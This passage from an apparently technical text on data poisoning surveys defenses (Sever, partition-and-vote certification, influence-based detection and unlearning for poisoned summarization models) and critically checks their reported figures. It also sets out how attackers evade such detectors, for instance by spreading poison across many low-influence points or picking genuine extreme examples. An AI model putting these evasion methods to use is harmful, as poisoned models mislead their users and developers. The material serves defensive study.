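Searching 96 settings for the worst result is stricter than testing one standard attack, but none of these attacks took the gradient filter into account when placing its points. Diakonikolas and colleagues did tune an attack against Sever in a regression experiment on drug activity. They chose points that cancel the clean gradient when all the weights are zero, so the decoy is in effect a model that always predicts zero. Sever's error stayed fairly small even with the settings chosen to raise it the most. However, they tuned only two numbers, and Koh and colleagues suggested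 a dedicated attack on Sever as future work.

The later results on neural networks were less encouraging, since Sever undid only a small part of the damage from TGDA and Gradient Canceling.

### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi proposed a defense that does not need to identify any poisoning points. The defender splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and predicts the class with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding a point does not move the others. Every random choice in training must also be fixed in advance. Under these conditions, r poisoning points can affect at most r models.

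Each affected model can switch its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two votes. If the gap is larger than 2r votes, no r added points can change the prediction.

Suppose a defender splits 10,000 emails into 101 parts of about 99 emails each and trains one model on each part. For one new email, 80 models vote "spam" and 21 vote "legitimate". Each poisoned email can change at most one model's vote, so 29 could narrow the result to 51 against 50, and a thirtieth could reverse it. The prediction is therefore safe from 29 poisoned emails, or 0.29% of the data. The defender sees only the votes after any poisoning, but if up to 29 emails were poisoned, removing them would still leave "spam" in the lead, so the clean data must give the same prediction.

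This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the formula, the models and the data, and it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Unlike the min-max bound, it does not require a convex loss or access to the clean data. Identical copies of a poisoning point all fall into the same part, so they can change only one vote, but an attacker can alter the copies slightly to spread them across parts.

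Each model, however, learns from little data. Even if all k models agree, the guarantee covers fewer than k/2 poisoning points. Protecting against the 124 poisoning emails that make up 3% of Enron would take 249 models in full agreement, each trained on about 17 emails. A larger data set would not help, because 3% poisoning would require proportionally more models, leaving each with about 17 examples. The method works better against an attacker who can add a fixed number of points to a very large data set.

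The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time. An input may have no protection if the models disagree on it, and a protected prediction can still be wrong if training on the clean data would have produced the same mistake.

### Influence scores in the defender's hands

The influence formula can estimate a training point's effect without a separate training run, so it is similar to RONI but faster. A defender with clean validation data can use it to look for points with an unusually large effect on the validation loss.

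*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies this idea to language models trained to summarize documents. Each training example pairs a document with a summary. The attacker poisons some pairs by reversing the summary's sentiment, inserting toxic language, altering a fact or adding a demographic bias.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on all the document-summary pairs, then estimates each pair's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, using a fast approximation in place of the inverse Hessian. The defender ranks the pairs by absolute influence and checks the top 20% further. Other programs compare each summary's sentiment and facts with the document and look for toxic or biased language. A pair that fails any of these tests counts as poisoned.

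The last step is unlearning. The defender adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the detected pairs, whereas ordinary training reduces it. The defender takes at most 50 small steps and stops early if the model's summaries of clean documents get noticeably worse.

Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six data sets. When 10% of the pairs were poisoned, the top 20% by influence contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned pairs, depending on the model and type of attack. After the second check, precision, the share of flagged pairs that were poisoned, was 86% to 96%. The reported recall, the share of poisoned pairs that the defender found, was 84% to 94%.

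These figures are inconsistent if recall is measured over all the poisoned pairs. The second check can find only pairs in the top 20%, yet the reported recall is higher than the share of all poisoned pairs in that group. Recall may instead be measured only over the poisoned pairs in the top 20%, in which case the whole procedure found about 60% to 80% of all the poisoned pairs.

The defense also relies heavily on the second check. Even if the top 20% contains 86% of the poisoned pairs, only 43% of these candidates are poisoned, and the rest are clean pairs with high influence. Raising precision above 90% requires tests that match the attacker's goal, so poisoned pairs might pass if the defender did not anticipate that goal.

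Unlearning removed the unwanted behavior in 85.3% of cases on average and reduced ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, by only 0.004. Retraining without the poisoned pairs removed it in every case. For the smaller models, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining 18, so the time saved hardly justifies the weaker result. Unlearning is easier to justify for larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took hours.

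### Spreading influence thinly

A detector that ranks training points by influence can catch a point chosen for its high influence. However, an attacker can instead use more points with less influence each, since their effects on the validation loss add up to a first approximation.

Suppose the clean points' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker needs a total effect of 300. A hundred points with a score of 3 would achieve this, but only about 0.3% of clean points have scores that extreme. To evade the detector, the attacker could use points with a score of 1.2, just outside the top 20%, but would then need 250 of them, two and a half times as many. This protects the defender only if they can limit how much data the attacker adds.

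Thota and Nilizadeh tested one attacker who spreads the poison evenly across pairs with high, medium and low influence, and another who mixes several kinds of harmful change. In all the results, 10% of the pairs were poisoned.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Behavior removed by unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| spread over influence levels | 84.6% | 73.8% | 89.2% |
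| mixed kinds of change | 87.3% | 85.9% | 90.8% |

Spreading the influence caused the largest fall in recall, but the true effect may be larger. If two thirds of the poisoned pairs had medium or low influence, most of those should never have reached the second check, and recall across all the poisoned pairs could not have been 73.8%. The paper's introduction also gives a range of 78–82% for recovery under adaptive attacks, which is below every figure in the last column. The experiment supports the claim that spreading influence weakens the detector but does not establish by how much.

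Thota and Nilizadeh also propose a test of the finished model that does not use influence. It measures how often small changes to a document's opening sentences make the model omit those sentences from its summary. Poisoned models were more sensitive to such changes, and the test still detected them when the attacker had spread the influence. A defender can use the test to detect a problem, but not to identify the training pairs responsible.

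Influence scores have two further weaknesses. A targeted attack may affect the model's output on only one input, and if that input is missing from the defender's validation data, the poisoned points can have low average influence. The formula can also underestimate the combined effect of points that act together. With five copies of (2, −1) in the least-squares example, it estimates that deleting one copy would raise θ by 0.075, or 0.375 for all five, but deleting all five actually raises θ by 0.75.

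### Would a better model of normal data be enough?

The L2 and slab filters describe normal data crudely, as a ball and the space between two planes. A defender might hope to do better with a generative model, which learns the distribution of the data in enough detail to produce realistic examples. The model could reject many points that a ball accepts, such as emails with combinations of words that nobody would write.

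Koh and colleagues argue that for many natural distributions, including the normal distribution in several dimensions, an attacker could substantially skew averages of the data even if the defender had a perfect generative model.

A calculation shows how this can happen. In the earlier class with 784 independent features, typical points lie about 28 standard deviations from the center. If the features are normally distributed, the probability density depends only on distance from the center, so a point 28 standard deviations out in a single feature has about the same density as a typical clean point. If the attacker adds 3% poisoning points there, the average of that feature rises by about 0.8 standard deviations.

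The defender could add a rule against extreme values in single features, but the attacker could then choose a direction that combines many features. Every clean point is extreme in its own direction, so the poisoning points are suspicious only because so many of them are extreme in the same direction. A model that scores each point separately cannot detect this.

An attacker can shift an average even with genuine data by choosing which points to add. About 2.3% of clean points lie more than two standard deviations from the mean in any given direction, and their average distance is about 2.4 standard deviations. Adding 3% more points like these would move the mean in that direction by about 0.07 standard deviations. Fabricated points can cause a much larger shift, but no test of individual points could distinguish the selected points from clean data, because they are real examples.

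Koh and colleagues also point to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an image classifier fail. Attackers find them by searching for inputs with high loss under a given model. The min-max attack chooses its poisoning points with the same kind of search, so an attacker might be able to combine the two methods to get past a generative model.

An imperfect filter can still be useful, however, and on some data sets the attacker can do little damage. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when this happens for logistic regression that updates its parameters after each new example. The attacker knows the filter but cannot change it, because the defender fits it to clean data in advance.

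Limiting the length of each point offers little protection in this setting. The attacker can bring the parameters as close as they like to any target, and the number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. With a filter on distance to the class centroid, protection depends on the radius. If the accepted region for either class extends past the origin, it contains short points in every direction, which the attacker can use to push the parameters any way they like. If the region is small enough to contain no points that push toward the attacker's target, the attacker cannot reach that target with any number of poisoning points.

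This condition explains why high-dimensional data are hard to protect. In the example with 784 features, the filter needs a radius of about 28. If the centroids are only 4 units from the origin, both regions include the origin. With few features and widely separated classes, a much smaller radius is enough. Wang and colleagues likewise report that the defenses work well on easy classification problems and attackers succeed more often when the classes are close together.

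Wang and colleagues also conclude that the slab filter may be highly effective, although Koh and colleagues found that it could not replace the L2 filter. The findings may differ because Wang and colleagues combine the slab with a limit on each point's length, which stops the attacker from moving a point arbitrarily far in the directions the slab ignores.
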